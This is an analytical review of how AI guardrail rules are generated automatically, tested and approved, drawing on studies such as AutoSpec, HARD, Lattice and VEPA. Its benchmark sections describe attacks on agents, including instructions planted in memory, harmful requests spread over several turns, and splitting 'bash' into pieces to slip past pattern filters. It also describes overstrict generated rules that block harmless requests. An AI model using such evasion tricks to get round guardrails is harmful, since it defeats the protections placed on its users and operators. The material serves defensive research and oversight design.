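# Change control and human sign-off for automatically generated AI safety rules

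## What an automatically generated safety rule is and how software changes are approved

A guardrail is a component outside an AI model that allows, blocks or reroutes requests to the model, the model's answers, or the actions the model tries to take through other software. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a guardrail that stops a request connected with child exploitation before the model processes it. Companies could instead train the main model to refuse, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training is expensive to update and leaves no other protection once somebody gets round it.

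A safety rule is whatever determines a guardrail's decisions. People used to write these rules by hand or label the examples from which a classifier learned them. Language models now do part of that work. In rule synthesis, a model receives cases that the guardrail got wrong and writes or revises a rule to correct them. This raises an old concern in software engineering, change control, which is the procedure for proposing, testing, approving, releasing, recording and, if necessary, undoing a change. The question is whether a machine-written rule may reach users before sign-off, which is recorded approval by a named person with the authority to reject the rule.

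Guardrail rules that are too lax let through harmful requests or actions, called misses, and rules that are too strict stop harmless ones, called false blocks. According to *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), even a well-judged rule becomes outdated because the system around it keeps changing, as developers update the model, connect new tools and rewrite the instructions. New risks also come from combinations of actions. Reading a password file and then calling an outside service may amount to theft, even though each action may be harmless on its own.

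### Four forms of a safety rule

The simplest automatically generated safety rule is a logical condition. AutoSpec revises rules for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) using actions that people have marked safe or unsafe. One of its rules blocks an action that destroys files unless the files are temporary. An update adds, removes or loosens a term in such a condition, and a person can read the change in seconds. But each term is itself a small program, so someone who approves "unless the files are temporary" is also trusting the code that decides which files are temporary.

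A written policy is a text in ordinary language that a model consults every time it judges a request. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses one to stop programmers from pasting passwords or confidential business data into coding assistants. The policy has 106 lines. Improving it took about 15 minutes and ten added lines, including a rule that a "test" password in a real format still counts as a password. Anybody can read such a change, but its effect is harder to know because it depends on the model that applies the policy. With one model, the policy stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts in the final test. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same file stopped 64.1% and produced nearly five times the rate of false blocks. A company can therefore substantially change the effect of its rule by switching models, without editing the text.

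Rules can also take the form of program code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has offered agent policies of this type on general release since March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a service that converts plain English into Cedar, a programming language for permissions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) produces Cedar from whole policy documents, using a loop in which a model drafts the code and a critic points out problems. A programmer can read exactly the code that runs, but omissions are hard to notice because code that lacks a condition can still be valid and look finished. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a special check for one such omission, in which the original policy lets people see "their own records" but the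 generated code lacks the condition about ownership.

The last form is the weights of a classifier, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ming and colleagues update a guardrail of 1.7 billion parameters, and no person can read the difference between two versions of it. People can read the training material, which for Ming and colleagues is about 4,000 machine-written examples per update. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a readable written constitution, from which a model generates the training examples. But the text shapes behaviour only indirectly, because a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. OpenAI's product applies a written policy directly, but the company concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. The form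 that is hardest for people to read and check may therefore be the most accurate.

### One update, from report to complaint

The case below is invented but broadly follows the system of Ming and colleagues, who mention a bank's report of missed gambling requests as a typical starting point.

A bank runs a chat assistant behind a guardrail that it buys from a supplier. The bank's compliance officer finds that the assistant has been helping people place bets online and complains to the supplier. An analyst at the supplier reads the complaint and decides whether it shows a gap in the guardrail worth closing. The analyst can already refuse at this stage, because the requests may turn out to be harmless or the bank may want something that other customers would object to.

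If the analyst agrees, a model drafts a rule. The draft might be an extra condition, a paragraph of policy, some lines of code or a few thousand training examples. At this point, a person could read the draft or a sample of it and approve, amend or reject it.

Then come the tests. An acceptance gate is an automatic test that a proposed rule must pass before it takes effect. Even where no person looks at the individual rule, some person has chosen the test cases and the pass mark, and a person can inspect the failures. The usual measures come from four counts. Park and colleagues' final test, with 927 prompts, gives a real set:

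| | Guardrail stopped it | Guardrail let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts | 355 | 13 (misses) | 368 |
| Harmless prompts | 17 (false blocks) | 542 | 559 |

Precision is the share of stopped prompts that deserved it: 355 out of 372, or 95.4%. Recall is the share of sensitive prompts that the guardrail stopped: 355 out of 368, or 96.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as twice the correct stops divided by twice the correct stops plus all the errors:

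F1 = (2 × 355) / (2 × 355 + 17 + 13) = 0.96

Two features of these numbers matter for approving rules. First, F1 gives misses and false blocks equal weight, but Park and colleagues think a miss is worse, since a leaked password stays leaked and a false block only annoys a programmer. Second, precision depends on how common sensitive prompts are. In this test, 40% of the prompts were sensitive. If 1% were, the same error rates would produce about three false blocks for every correct one.

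A new version can also score better overall while wrongly deciding some cases that the old version decided correctly. Each of these cases is a regression. Researchers call it a negative flip, a term that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines for updates of image classifiers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, show that negative flips occur in language models too. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of the Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale and its successor chose the howler monkey. If an updated gambling rule fixes 50 misses but creates 20 new false blocks, its total score improves even though it now blocks 20 people who had no trouble before. The rate of negative flips depends on the denominator, so it helps to ask which one a supplier uses. If the old version decided 800 of 1,000 cases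 correctly and the new one gets 40 of those wrong, the rate is 4% by the method in *Positive-Congruent Training*, which divides by all the cases, and 5% by Sheng and Lu's method, which divides by the cases that the old version decided correctly.

If the gambling rule passes, the supplier can still run it in shadow mode before releasing it to customers. In this mode, the system applies the rule to live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a product that does this and counts how often the new rule would have changed the outcome. A person can review that count before approving the rule, but somebody has to read a sample of the changes to find out whether they would have been right. AWS recommends days or weeks of real traffic for tuning a filter's threshold, and the guardrail continues to miss the bets during that time.

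The next step up is a canary release, in which the supplier enforces the rule for a small share of traffic and widens the release only if the measurements stay acceptable. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, the untouched traffic serves as the control group. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. A person can approve each widening, or a program can do it by comparing the two groups.

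The rule goes out to everyone. A week later, a customer of the bank complains that the assistant refused to discuss how to block gambling payments on his own card. This kind of false block is fairly predictable; Ming and colleagues deliberately include harmless examples on the same topic in their training data so that the classifier does not learn to refuse the whole subject. The supplier can now order a rollback, a return to the earlier version. In the AWS product, an operator can switch an enforced rule back to recording only, and the change takes effect within seconds. But a rollback also brings back the original miss, so someone has to choose between the two errors until a better rule is ready. That rule is another update and requires the same decisions.

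### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments have long accepted that some changes need more scrutiny than others. The common vocabulary comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. According to ITIL, its current fifth version builds on the concepts of the fourth. ITIL distinguishes changes by when they are approved.

Each normal change needs its own approval. Stanford UIT's *Change Types* requires technical approval, business approval and the agreement of a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. A normal change submitted too late for the usual lead time becomes "expedited" but follows the same approval process.

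An emergency change is made first, then recorded, reviewed and approved. Stanford allows this only to restore a failed service or prevent an imminent failure, and its examples include repairing a critical security flaw.

A standard change is a type of change that is approved in advance. Stanford grants this status only to low-risk, repeatable tasks that have gone through the normal procedure at least three to five times without trouble. Details such as a patch version, port number or server name may vary each time.

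There are options between full review and no review, because the approver need not be a committee. Metro State's *Change Enablement* summarises ITIL's fourth version as encouraging organisations to delegate authority for normal changes to colleagues or even to automated tests, with scrutiny in proportion to risk. On that reading, an acceptance gate can count as the approval.

The gambling rule could be a normal change, or it could reasonably be an emergency change if criminals were exploiting the gap that afternoon. It is doubtful that it qualifies as a standard change, though a supplier with many updates may be tempted to treat it as one. Stanford's template fixes the task and leaves a few blanks to fill in, whereas the content of a machine-written rule is new each time. A narrow type of update might qualify, such as one that can only add web addresses to a list of known fraud sites. Approving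 in advance any rule the model writes, provided it passes the tests, would cover much more.

### Three things a person can approve

Suppliers can truthfully describe very different arrangements as having a human in the loop, so it helps to ask exactly what the person is approving.

A person may approve the reason for starting an update. In Ming and colleagues' system, which the security company Sangfor runs in production, staff confirm that a new threat is real, then step in only for cases that the automatic process cannot finish. An analyst who confirms that gambling requests are getting through has not considered whether the new rule will also refuse a man who wants to block gambling payments on his card.

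A person may approve the rule itself. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts rules about what an agent may do with its tools. A solver, a program that searches systematically for counterexamples, then looks for any situation in which the drafted rules would violate one of a fixed list of security requirements. Administrators confirm the rules that pass this check before any take effect. The solver can test only the requirements that somebody wrote down, so the administrators still have to judge whether the rules make sense.

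A person may instead approve the procedure that produces rules: which model writes them, which tests are run on them, what score they need, how far a canary release may spread and what triggers a rollback. As with a standard change, this approval covers rules that have not been written yet, and nobody reviews them individually afterward.

One argument for adding rules quickly is that, until a rule is in place, the guardrail misses requests that somebody already knows to be harmful. Before automation, Sangfor's staff needed from a few days to a couple of weeks for each new threat and could handle three or four a month, while new variants of attacks appear daily. Ming and colleagues report that the automatic process takes 16 to 24 hours. Ma and colleagues add that maintaining rules by hand requires scarce experts, who cannot keep up with the systems they guard. Slow approval can also keep harmless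 users locked out. OpenAI, for example, often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Frequent releases are smaller, and Google's engineers prefer them partly because a small change is easier to undo.

One reason for human review is that generated rules can be flawed. In *AIR* (2026), rules that GPT-5 wrote for agents worked well overall, but some fitted the given examples too closely and others were too abstract to connect with any concrete risk, so the paper calls for people to validate and correct them. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar problem in rules for a self-driving subsystem, where forcing the model to write in the correct form did not prevent changes that the evidence didn't justify. AWS sells machine-written policies but advises customers, in *StartPolicyGeneration*,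 to review them and test them without enforcement before using them in production. Dong and colleagues want guardrails to go through the kind of development process that engineers use for safety-critical software. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that evidence of an update's usefulness is not permission to apply it more widely, and that a series of locally sensible choices can accumulate into drift. With guardrails, the result would be policy drift. After 200 updates, for example, a bank's assistant might refuse to discuss gambling, debt and perhaps bankruptcy, although nobody decided that it should. The bank may then be unable to say who decided this when a customer asks, or when the law requires it to answer a regulator.

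## Benchmark experiments: how machines write safety rules and where the rules fail

Most of the evidence that machines can write good safety rules comes from benchmarks, collections of examples with an agreed answer for each. A program revises the rules using one part of the collection, and researchers then score them on the rest, called the held-out data. The held-out score matters much more than the score on the examples used for revision, because a rule can fit those examples and work badly on anything else, a problem called overfitting. In the experiments below, automatic revision usually helped, often by a lot. But in one experiment, a program replaced rules that missed 1 of 38 unsafe cases with rules that missed 26.

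### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026, starts from expert-written rules. Those rules, and the language for writing them, come from *AgentSpec* (2025), an earlier system for restricting agents. AutoSpec also needs a library of 16 to 24 ready-made conditions for each kind of agent, such as whether a piece of code deletes files. It learns from traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did, each labeled safe or unsafe.

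The labels apply to whole traces but the rules examine single events, so AutoSpec counts a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it. This suits human reviewers, who can often tell that a session went wrong without knowing which step caused the problem.

The system then repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the false blocks and misses, which serve as counterexamples.
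2. It uses inductive logic programming to find conditions that separate the misses from the false blocks. This technique searches for the simplest logical statement that is true of every example in one group and of none in the other.
3. It turns those conditions into possible edits. A candidate may combine several edits, because repairing a miss can create new false blocks. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit at a time, F1 on code fell from 0.98 to 0.72.
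4. It scores every candidate on the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1. Ties go to the candidate with higher precision, then fewer unresolved errors, then fewer rules. If no candidate beats the current rules, AutoSpec stops.

The last step is an acceptance gate, and no person takes part in it. The edits come from a fixed menu of four:

| Edit | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
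| Add a condition | Block if A | Block if A and B | Blocks less |
| Add an exception | Block if A | Block if A, unless B | Blocks less |
| Add a branch | Block if A | Block if A, or if C | Blocks more |
| Relax | Block if A and B | Block if A | Blocks more |

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with ten unsafe scripts, 15 safe ones, and a rule that blocks every script that makes a network call. In the first round, AutoSpec finds that the rule blocks nine safe scripts that only run a package manager, a tool that downloads software components. The condition "is a package manager" identifies these scripts, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception, which raises precision to 0.75.

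In the second round, one unsafe script is still getting through. It steals credentials and reaches the network by way of a separate process, which the "network call" condition does not recognise. Adjusting the exception would not help, because the rule never fires on this script in the first place. The logic program finds that the script reads credentials and contacts an outside host, a combination absent from the false blocks. AutoSpec adds this as a branch, and the finished rule is:

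Block if (network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an outside host).

The finished rule stops all ten unsafe scripts, but it also stops some harmless ones. After the first round, it correctly stopped nine scripts with a precision of 0.75, which means it also stopped three harmless ones. Those three remain blocked because adding a branch cannot unblock anything. A human reviewer might also worry about the exception that lets package managers use the network freely, because installing untrusted software is one of the 25 kinds of risk in RedCode, the benchmark from which Ma and colleagues took their unsafe code. None of the ten unsafe scripts in the example seems to exploit this exception, so the loop produces no evidence against it.

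### AutoSpec's results

The full experiment used 291 traces. Agents that run code accounted for 191: 91 unsafe traces from RedCode and 100 safe ones that GPT-5.1-Codex generated. The other 100 came from simulated household robots, and 52 of these were unsafe, such as when a robot carried liquid near electronics. Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the expert rules and with three alternatives. The first was a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each label. The second made random edits and kept the best. The third was a version of AutoSpec without logic programming, which chose conditions by counting how many traces they covered.

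| | Code: F1 | Code: false blocks | Code: misses | Robots: F1 | Robots: false blocks | Robots: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 | 1 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Language model as classifier | 0.813 | 0 | 12 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 | 1 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 | 0 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

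The experts' rules were much too strict for code and much too lax for robots. AutoSpec corrected both in four or five rounds, taking at most about 20 seconds on a laptop. Ten practitioners found its rules easier to understand and edit than the classifier's decisions.

These scores are probably too high. Ma and colleagues describe them as held-out results, but the robot figures are based on all 52 unsafe robot traces in the dataset. AutoSpec's code figures imply 48 unsafe traces, whereas those for every other method imply 38. The scores of 0.980 and 0.933 are also identical to those Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the traces on which AutoSpec tuned its rules.

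In a separate test that looks cleaner, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and Ma and colleagues scored it on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 on code and 0.842 on robots, both much higher than any score for the expert rules, even allowing for the different selection of traces. On code, the new rules produced no false blocks in this test and missed about one unsafe trace in 12.

The choice of safe examples may also have made the code test easier. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Codex for harmless operations that resembled the risky ones but did not trigger the security conditions AutoSpec uses to build its rules. Real programmers don't try to avoid those conditions, and plenty of ordinary code deletes files or reads system folders.

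### An automatic improvement that made protection worse

The version without logic programming used the same edits and acceptance gate as AutoSpec. It helped on robots, cutting the misses from 35 to 26, but on code it produced the sort of accident that approval is supposed to prevent. The expert rules had caught 37 of the 38 unsafe code traces, with 31 false blocks. The revised rules produced no false blocks but caught only 12 unsafe traces, reducing recall from 0.974 to 0.316.

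This update would have looked like a success to the agent's users. Precision was perfect, so programmers whose harmless code had been blocked would have had no more reason to complain. The 25 additional misses would have been noticed only if someone had checked for them or one had caused visible damage.

The acceptance gate guarantees only that the score does not fall on the traces used for tuning. Ma and colleagues conclude that the program over-specialised to those traces, where its precision was also perfect. They do not make clear how many unsafe traces it missed there. If it missed two-thirds there too, the gate should have rejected the revision, and the fault would lie in how the gate worked or in the starting rule. Either way, a second automatic test on fresh traces would have caught the problem, since F1 on the held-out data dropped from 0.698 to 0.480. This case therefore supports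 held-out tests more than it supports having a person read each rule. But people are still needed to label the fresh traces and to keep them away from the program that writes the rules.

Language models overfit in a more familiar way when they write rules directly. In *AgentSpec*, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for code agents after seeing a tenth of the risky cases, and the rules stopped 87% of the rest. Some of the failures came from rules that were too literal. For instance, a rule against deleting critical configuration files might cover only the files and folders in the examples. The model could also write rules that were far too broad. When told to prevent a robot from causing damage by pouring liquids, it banned pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

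GPT-5's flawed rules in *AIR* were similar. One mentioned putting a metal fork in a microwave, so it may miss other dangerous objects. Another warned that a "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which leads to more false blocks. A person would spot either fault quickly, but would find it harder to notice that a folder is missing from a long list of sensitive ones.

Safety rules can become much less protective, or make an agent much less useful, when the agent gets new tools or a new model. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), AgentSpec rules written for one set of office tasks caught almost no attacks in another. A rule about sending a Slack message has no effect on an email. In the same experiments, a list of permitted actions based on one model's normal behaviour blocked between 50% and 90% of harmless Slack tasks when applied to agents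 built on Llama and Mistral models.

### Sending each failure to the right kind of rule

AutoSpec can only combine conditions that somebody has already programmed. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system from August 2026 that has no library of such conditions. Language models write its rules from scratch, partly as text and partly as code.

HARD runs an agent against a set of attacks and collects the attacks that succeed. A model then sorts these failures. Failures that depend on judgment, such as whose instructions the agent should follow, go to a written policy that the agent reads. Failures with a recognisable harmful command go to an executable gate, a list of patterns that blocks matching tool calls. This gate is part of the guardrail, not an acceptance gate. If the sorting model's confidence in choosing the gate is below 0.55, the failure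 goes to the policy instead, because a badly chosen pattern would block harmless work.

Updates to the two parts carry different risks. An update can only add rules to the gate, so it cannot remove old protection, but false blocks may pile up. A model rewrites the whole policy each time and may merge or generalise earlier clauses, so an update could weaken protection that used to work. AutoSpec would at least compare the old and new versions, but the procedure Ruan and colleagues describe for HARD includes no such comparison. HARD processes failures in batches of eight, and each update takes effect before the next batch.

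Two of their examples show why it helps to have both kinds of rule. In one, an attacker asks the agent to list programs that run with administrator powers on a Linux machine, supposedly for a security audit. After a single failure, the gate had a pattern that blocked the command. The policy produced from the same failure still allowed it, because it made an exception for authorised defenders and nothing checked whether the person asking was one. In the other example, the attacker wants a software package that secretly steals cloud credentials. The revised policy led the agent to refuse, but the gate's new pattern missed the malicious code. The pattern only matched if the name of a credential and a word connected with administrator access were on the same line, and the code had them on different lines.

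Ruan and colleagues tested HARD mostly on *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark of 496 tasks whose designers specified the safe behaviour in advance. They used half of the tasks for each type of attack for tuning and half for testing. Direct malicious requests succeeded 66.3% of the time with no added defence, 36.1% with the best of three hand-written defences, and 12.1% with HARD. For attacks that plant false instructions in the agent's memory, the rates were 63.9%, 36.5% and 13.9%, in the same order. These figures come from the main results table. The running text gives 15.4% and 6.7% for HARD, so the exact values are in doubt, but both sets show attacks succeeding far less often with HARD than with the hand-written defences.

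The results depended heavily on which model wrote the rules. Ruan and colleagues tried four models on the memory attacks, and the rules from each one reduced the attack success rate, to between 7.7% and 20.3%. But with GPT-5.5's rules, the agent's score for completing the user's legitimate task during an attack fell from 57.8% without any rules to 7.2%. On ordinary tasks with no attack it scored 94.9%, about the same as with the other models' rules. An acceptance gate that checked only attack success and ordinary usefulness would have let this update through. Noticing the problem would take a test of task completion during attacks, or a person watching the agent at work.

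HARD also provides the clearest measurement of overfitting in executable rules. In one experiment, the attacker spread a harmful request over several turns, each of which looked plausible. Ruan and colleagues let only the gate evolve, and after five rounds it had 97 added rules. The attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the attacks used for tuning, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on held-out attacks.

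In this test, held-out attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against the policy alone and 12.1% of the time against the policy and gate together, so adding the gate made the agent less safe. Ruan and colleagues think that the sorting model sent many failures to the gate, which left the policy with fewer chances to learn general principles. One attacker split the name of the command program "bash" into "ba" and "sh", stored the halves separately and joined them at the end. None of the 18 gate rules matched, because the full name never appeared in the command, and the policy had never learned to guard against such tricks. Somebody who approved the 18 rules one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

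Guardrail code written by a model can also be insecure. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found vulnerabilities in over 20% of model-written guardrail tools before auditing, as reported in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*.

HARD uses another language model, GLM-5, to judge whether each attack succeeded, so people do not need to label each run. HARD treats these verdicts as correct. GLM-5 both selects the failures HARD learns from and scores the final test. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, HARD will never write a rule against it, and the test results will not show the gap.

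### Continuous updates without human labels

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, January 2026) describes a guardrail system that builds written rules from 100 labelled conversations, then keeps revising them using unlabelled conversations.

In the building stage, a model plays out three-turn conversations based on the labelled ones and checks which rules fire. It broadens a rule after a related miss, writes a new rule for an unrelated one and narrows any rule that caused a false block. It also deletes rules that never fire and merges similar ones. If F1 falls below the best score so far, the system goes back to the best version. The number of rules fell from 23 to six, and F1 on the 100 conversations rose from 82% to 93%. This stage cost about $20 and took 46 minutes with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very dated model.

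F1 was 91% on 652 held-out conversations, which suggests only mild overfitting. On the same test, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails scored 87% and Meta's LlamaGuard scored 66%. Six readable rules are also much easier for a person to review than 97 patterns.

Even so, the error rate would be a problem in ordinary use. The reported precision and recall imply that the rules blocked about 34 of the 326 harmless conversations, which made up half of the test set. Broadhurst and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day. At the same error rate, it would wrongly interrupt around 10,000 of them, assuming almost all were harmless. The real number would presumably be lower, because most customers ask about less sensitive subjects than the people in the benchmark do.

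Some labels in the building stage may also be wrong. A person labelled each original conversation, but the system tests its rules on the simulated version and carries the original label over. If the simulation of a harmful conversation is harmless, a rule that correctly doesn't flag it is scored as a miss.

The second stage needs a different source of truth, so the system runs its own rules alongside a general-purpose guardrail and treats conversations that the guardrail flags but its own rules allow as possible misses. A model then writes adversarial variations on these conversations, and the system revises its rules in response. In a trial on 100 conversations about ethics, this process found eight gaps, generated 24 test cases and made five updates. F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

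This approach depends on the general guardrail being right. If the guardrail wrongly flags a harmless conversation about, say, a family quarrel, Lattice may broaden a rule to block more conversations like it. The initial comparison also looks only for cases where Lattice's rules seem too lax, not for conversations that they block and the general guardrail allows. Lattice can still narrow a rule after finding false alarms among the adversarial variations, but over many updates this one-way comparison would probably make the rules stricter.

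Lattice has an acceptance gate that reverts an update if F1 falls, but computing F1 requires correct labels. The benchmark could supply them for the ethics conversations, but in deployment people or another model would have to provide them. The published algorithm also appears to measure the improvement on the same 100 conversations that prompted the updates, so the rise to 93% is weak evidence of performance on new conversations. And because the gate accepts any update that leaves F1 unchanged, it would accept a revision that stops wrongly blocking one group of users but starts wrongly blocking another of the same size.

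### Small samples, fixed labels and users who do not react

Some of these test sets are too small to reveal uncommon errors. AutoSpec's code comparison uses 38 unsafe traces for most methods, so one missed trace changes recall by almost three percentage points. Ruan and colleagues measured ordinary usefulness on 25 tasks. A new rule that broke one harmless task in 50 would have about a 60% chance of breaking none of the 25, but a company with a million users would receive complaints about it the same day.

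Benchmark labels can be wrong. *AgentSpec* reports that its rules, when tested on RedCode, flagged 333 programs that agents had written in response to risky instructions. The researchers inspected the programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. These included all 24 programs in the category for unsafe deserialization, a way of loading stored data that can execute hidden code. Ma and colleagues labelled their traces by hand, which should catch some of these cases. But an automatic loop cannot check whether a label is correct. If a harmless trace is labelled "unsafe", AutoSpec treats it as a miss and looks for an edit that blocks it.

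Ma and colleagues expect labels in deployment to come from users and reviewers, for instance when someone approves or rejects an action the agent proposes. A user who approves a risky action in a hurry would then also be labeling it safe for AutoSpec, and an attacker with an account could do the same on purpose. None of the experiments here tests how careless or hostile labeling affects the rules.

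Real users also change their behaviour when the rules change. Ruan and colleagues tested attackers who rewrite a direct request after seeing how the agent responds. With HARD, 26.5% of these attacks succeeded, a small improvement on 30.1% with the best hand-written defence and 36.1% with no defence. Legitimate users may rephrase a request that the guardrail has blocked, or give up and use a tool with no guardrail, and a benchmark of fixed tasks records neither.

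In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1,024 tasks in sequence and let each rule update affect only later tasks. They criticise the usual practice of revising rules repeatedly on the same tasks, because a deployed system meets each task once and learns the outcome only afterwards. With fixed safeguards, 28.4% of the tasks ended unsafely. When the system revised its written instructions and permissions after every task, this fell to 18.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 43.8% to 75.2%. This is better evidence for frequent automatic updates than a score on a fixed test set. However, the system still received feedback after every task on whether the outcome had been safe, and the order of the tasks was fixed, so no attacker could respond to a new rule by changing tactics.

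## Experiments with automatic checks in place of a human reviewer

Most of the systems in those experiments released a rule as soon as it raised a score or a model had finished writing it. Some newer systems add automatic checks before release that do part of a reviewer's job. A program can look for contradictions between rules, a second model can look for security flaws in generated code, and a statistical test can hold a rule back until enough cases support it. Such checks stop many bad updates, including some that a person would probably overlook. But they depend on labels, vocabularies and thresholds that somebody has to supply, and in several experiments these inputs were the weak point.

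The most thorough of these systems is *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina released in October 2026. In *VEPA*, a language model can propose changes to a guardrail's rules but cannot put them into effect. A conventional program verifies each proposal, and a statistical test then determines which of the verified rules may take effect.

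### How VEPA checks a proposed rule

VEPA's rules apply to typed events rather than raw text. A small language model, the parser, turns each thing an agent does into an event, a form with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The fields take their values from fixed lists, so data might be "public" or "confidential". If the record doesn't determine a value, the parser should enter "unknown".

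A rule pairs a condition on these fields with a decision to allow or refuse. For example, a rule might be to refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external. If no active rule covers an event, a fallback decides. In the tests, the fallback was another language model.

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible event satisfies both conditions. If the model proposes a new rule that allows anything whose purpose is an audit, a confidential file on its way to an external auditor would satisfy both this rule and the one above. The verifier would reject the proposal and send the conflicting pair back to the model, which could then narrow the older rule to exclude audits. Because the lists of values are finite, the verifier can check every event that the form can express, including events that have never happened, which no test set does and a person reading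 a hundred rules would struggle to do.

VEPA treats regressions less strictly. It keeps the labelled events that the previous rules decided correctly, and counts a regression if the new rules decide one of them wrongly or no longer decide it at all. The count leaves out events that the fallback had handled correctly. If a new rule decides such an event wrongly, VEPA records an unrepaired failure rather than a regression, even though the user has lost something that used to work.

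At each update, the model may propose up to 30 patches that add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A conflict disqualifies a patch. Each patch that passes the verifier gets one score for how well it repairs known failures and another for how well it preserves correct decisions, so regressions lower a patch's score but don't disqualify it. The search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores and has the model improve on them, favoring candidates that behave differently from the rest. At the end, it ranks each candidate by the lower of its two scores and picks the highest.

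This last step favours changing the rules. If one candidate scores 0.90 on repair and 0.85 on preservation, and another scores 0.70 and 0.99, VEPA picks the first, although the second breaks much less. The existing rules always score zero on repair, because the failures are by definition events that those rules got wrong or left undecided, so they lose to any candidate that scores above zero on both measures. A cautious reviewer would often prefer the second candidate, or no change.

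A reviewer might also notice that a rule mishandles unknown values. A condition such as "the recipient is not external" is true when the recipient is unknown, so a rule that allows confidential data on that condition also allows it when the parser could not tell who the recipient was. The rule has to exclude "unknown" explicitly to prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues tell the model to add the exclusion, but a rule without it still meets every condition they list for a well-formed rule.

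### When a verified rule may act

A rule can pass the conflict check even if it reflects only a coincidence in a handful of events. VEPA therefore keeps each verified rule inactive until its record on labelled events is good enough. It takes all the labelled events that meet the rule's condition and counts those whose label agrees with the rule's decision (supports) and those whose label disagrees (contradictions).

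The counts feed an estimate of the rule's error rate, meaning the share of the events it covers that it decides wrongly. The estimate is a beta distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of possible error rates. It starts as Beta(a, b), where a and b express what the operator assumes before any evidence arrives, and becomes:

Beta(a + contradictions, b + supports)

The rule may act only if a chosen quantile of this distribution is at or below a threshold. For example, with a 95% quantile and a threshold of 0.10, there must be at least a 95% probability, given the evidence, that the rule errs on at most 10% of the events it covers.

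This example uses those values and a uniform prior, a = b = 1, which makes every error rate equally likely at the start. After 27 supporting cases and no contradictions, the quantile is 0.101 and the rule stays inactive. The 28th supporting case lowers it to 0.098, and the rule begins to act. If the next case contradicts the rule, the quantile rises to about 0.15 and VEPA deactivates the rule. The rule then needs 16 more supporting cases, 44 in all, before it can act again.

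Nguyen and colleagues also used a uniform prior, but their test was easier to pass. They set the threshold at 0.05 and compared it with the median of the distribution instead of a high quantile:

| Setting | Supports needed with no contradictions | Supports needed with one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Median, threshold 0.05 (VEPA's experiments) | 13 | 32 |
| 95% quantile, threshold 0.10 (the example above) | 28 | 44 |
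| 95% quantile, threshold 0.05 | 58 | 91 |

A median below 5% means only that the error rate is more likely than not to be below 5%. After 13 supporting cases, there is a 49% chance that the error rate is above 5%. A rule that is wrong one time in ten has about a 25% chance of getting its first 13 cases right and about a 5% chance of getting its first 28 right. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the set of active rules could grow quickly from sparse feedback, and they do not present it as a conservative bound.

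Even those odds assume that a rule is tested on fresh cases, but VEPA checks each new rule against its whole archive, including the failures that prompted the model to write the rule and the examples the search used to select it. A rule may therefore take effect as soon as it is created, based on evidence it was almost bound to fit. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the counts optimistic. They suggest that a stricter operator could count only feedback that arrives after the rule's creation, though rules would then take effect more slowly. They also note that VEPA repeats the test every time feedback arrives, which gives a bad rule many chances to pass, and that the calculation does not correct for this.

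Deletions do not go through the test, and the preservation score is the only check on them. A rule that the model removes stops applying, so an update can withdraw protection without 13 supporting cases, or even one.

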